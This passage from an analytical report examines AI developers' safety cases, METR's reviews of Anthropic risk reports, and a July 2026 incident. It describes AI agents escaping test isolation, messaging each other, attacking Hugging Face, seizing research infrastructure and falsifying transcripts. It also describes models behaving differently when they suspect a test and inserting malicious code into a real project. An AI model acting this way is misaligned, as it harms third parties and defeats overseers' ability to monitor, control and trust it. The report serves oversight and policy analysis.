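| 4 | The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is low |
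| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | It is somewhat likely that Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 |
| 7 | The list of ways in which misalignment could cause harm is good enough |
| 8 | The risk that someone makes a model misaligned on purpose is low |

For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that Anthropic fails to stop it. But the claims use words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" rather than numbers, so readers cannot calculate the risk.

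The argument depends most on claim 1. Several of the other claims rely on Anthropic having looked for bad behaviour and found little, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. If claim 1 is false, claims 3, 4 and 5 all become weaker. Anthropic lists four limitations that work much like defeaters, and the first is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, but Claude is an Anthropic model and so is not an independent judge of whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

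The report does disclose failures. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other problems, including agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources and training that put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. The grading matters for claim 1 because a model can learn to omit from its reasoning whatever a grader would punish.

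These disclosures count against the worry that developers only look for evidence in their own favour, though they cannot show what Anthropic missed. Anthropic also changed its conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Releasing the models anyway may have been the right decision, but an outsider can't tell from the two labels how far the risk would have to rise before Anthropic held a model back.

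### What METR disputed

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. Its sharpest criticism was of the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research was very low. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. From the original report alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. By the time of the review, however, other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the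 model could not do key parts of AI research.

METR therefore thought that Anthropic had probably reached an acceptable conclusion through a weak argument. Such a weakness is hard to discover unless the developer writes the argument down. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, but the updated review took those expected changes into account and still found the support inadequate.

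METR reviewed two sections of the August report under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. With so little access, they would have struggled to find false statements like those in the Nimrod safety case.

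Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its review of the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress that researchers would achieve without AI. Anthropic had revised it since the February report, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

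*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR separately estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October by about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision in November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. He thinks that such decisions usually turn out well, but that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel.

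Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but the public has to trust its reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations. The EU's AI Office can demand such documents by law, so it does not have to accept the same limit.

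### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence in these reports comes from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

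Anthropic used a narrower measure, counting cases in which a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It identified these cases with tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), citing the company's system card, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The measure excludes cases in which a model considered whether it was being tested but did not act on the thought, which may explain much of the gap between 43% and 96%.

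Suppose, as a bad case, that a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see this rate of misbehaviour:

0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

If the model hardly ever suspects it is being tested in real use, it will misbehave at about 25 times the rate measured in tests. Under the earlier formula for recognised tests, 3,000 clean results would count as only 120, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 2.5%.

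Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, suspicion changes the model's behaviour. One remedy would be to report results separately for transcripts with and without signs of suspicion.

A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can also make its behaviour worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that an attack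 would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model could dismiss any bad result as something the model would never do in reality.

A standard's test cannot detect the problem. If the standard allowed misbehaviour in 1% of tasks, the model in the example would pass with a rate of 0.2%, however often laboratories repeated the test. If the standard were a cited one, the model would then have the presumption of conformity.

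In a safety case, the developer would have to address the 96% figure with other evidence, such as monitoring of what the model does in use. But AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer that relies on monitoring because its tests have become less informative may find that both kinds of evidence are getting weaker.

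### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using fewer safeguards than it does for customers. It intended each AI agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

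Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers. The agents expected the test to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

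There were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not know how significant the messages were. The attack followed within days. OpenAI's security alerts picked up unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By then, agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

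OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it did not run on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

METR's account is more independent than a company's own report, but it has limits. METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also acknowledges considering, while drafting, whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the logs were not fully reliable evidence either.

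### The missing claim about isolation

Neither OpenAI nor METR compared the incident with a safety case, so the following comparison is this report's own analysis. A safety case for the tests would have needed a top-level claim such as "no agent can affect anything outside its own test environment while OpenAI measures how well its models can hack". That claim would have needed at least four sub-claims.

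| Sub-claim | Evidence OpenAI could have offered | Reason for doubt before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | It had tested and validated the environment | Agents had reached the internet in May |
| Agents cannot communicate with each other | Each worked in a separate environment | They shared a service for installing software, and a team had seen messages there |
| OpenAI would notice a failure in time | It monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents | The monitors did not cover these tests |
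| Staff would stop the tests until they understood a failure | A security team responded to the outage | Its leaders lacked important information from May |

The first sub-claim is close to circular. OpenAI ran the tests because it did not know how well the models could break into computer systems, but the isolation held only if they could not break out of it. The agents broke out through previously unknown flaws. A sound argument would have assumed that the models were as capable as they might turn out to be, and relied on measures that would still work. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly concludes from the institute's own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

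Isolation can also fail without the model doing anything clever. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth only while collecting transcripts for METR.

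A written safety case would probably not have revealed the unknown flaws, but it might well have revealed the gap in monitoring, because a reviewer would only have had to ask which monitors covered these tests. However, AI safety cases usually support a decision to release a model, as the cyberattack template does, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack. The incident therefore supports Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case must also cover development.

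EN 18286 would not have bound OpenAI in this case. It is for providers of high-risk systems, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, while the attack was under way. If OpenAI had followed it voluntarily, the relevant requirements would have been those listed in Article 17 of the AI Act on testing, incident reporting and the assignment of responsibility. An auditor might have found procedures for all three. The weak point was getting a warning from one team to the people who could stop the tests. An auditor would discover that only by following a real warning through the company.

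The EU's code fits better, because OpenAI had signed it and it requires signatories to assess and assign responsibility for risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and to protect their models and infrastructure. It is less clear whether these duties cover a model that the company never puts on the market. The Commission could not have enforced them in July anyway, because its powers over these models began on 2 August.

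OpenAI responded mostly with rules. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An inspector could check whether OpenAI follows either rule without having to judge an argument. Both rules deal with a failure that has already happened, as did the rule about mine shafts after Hartley Colliery.

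### Whether fast progress makes safety cases unrealistic

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who also worked on METR's investigation, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if progress is fast. Such a case would have to show that the risk of catastrophe is very small. Developers do not yet know how to show this for very capable models, and fast progress leaves them little time to learn. A company that could not make the case would have to stop while its competitors continued, and Greenblatt doubts that it would stop.

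Events since then mostly support him. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, partly because of its competitors, and kept releasing models after raising its estimate of the risk. OpenAI did interrupt some training after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, so companies can stop even at considerable cost. But OpenAI did so only in response to a break-in at another company, and no safety case was involved.

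The main reply is that a weaker safety case still exposes its assumptions. METR could criticise the staff survey because Anthropic had written down what it inferred from the results. Readers of the August report can see how much depends on claim 1. Outsiders had no comparable document about the isolation of OpenAI's tests, so they could not point out that the company's monitors did not cover those tests.

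Greenblatt also objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that this criticism applies to documents written to confirm a decision, not to safety cases that collect evidence throughout development. However, they think most AI safety cases so far were written to confirm a decision.

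A weak safety case can still be useful as a list of things to check, but it does harm if readers accept its conclusion that risk is "low" as a finding. Greenblatt's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on companies to hold back a model when their own safety case is unconvincing. It is a much weaker reason to excuse them from writing one, particularly where a regulator can stop the release.
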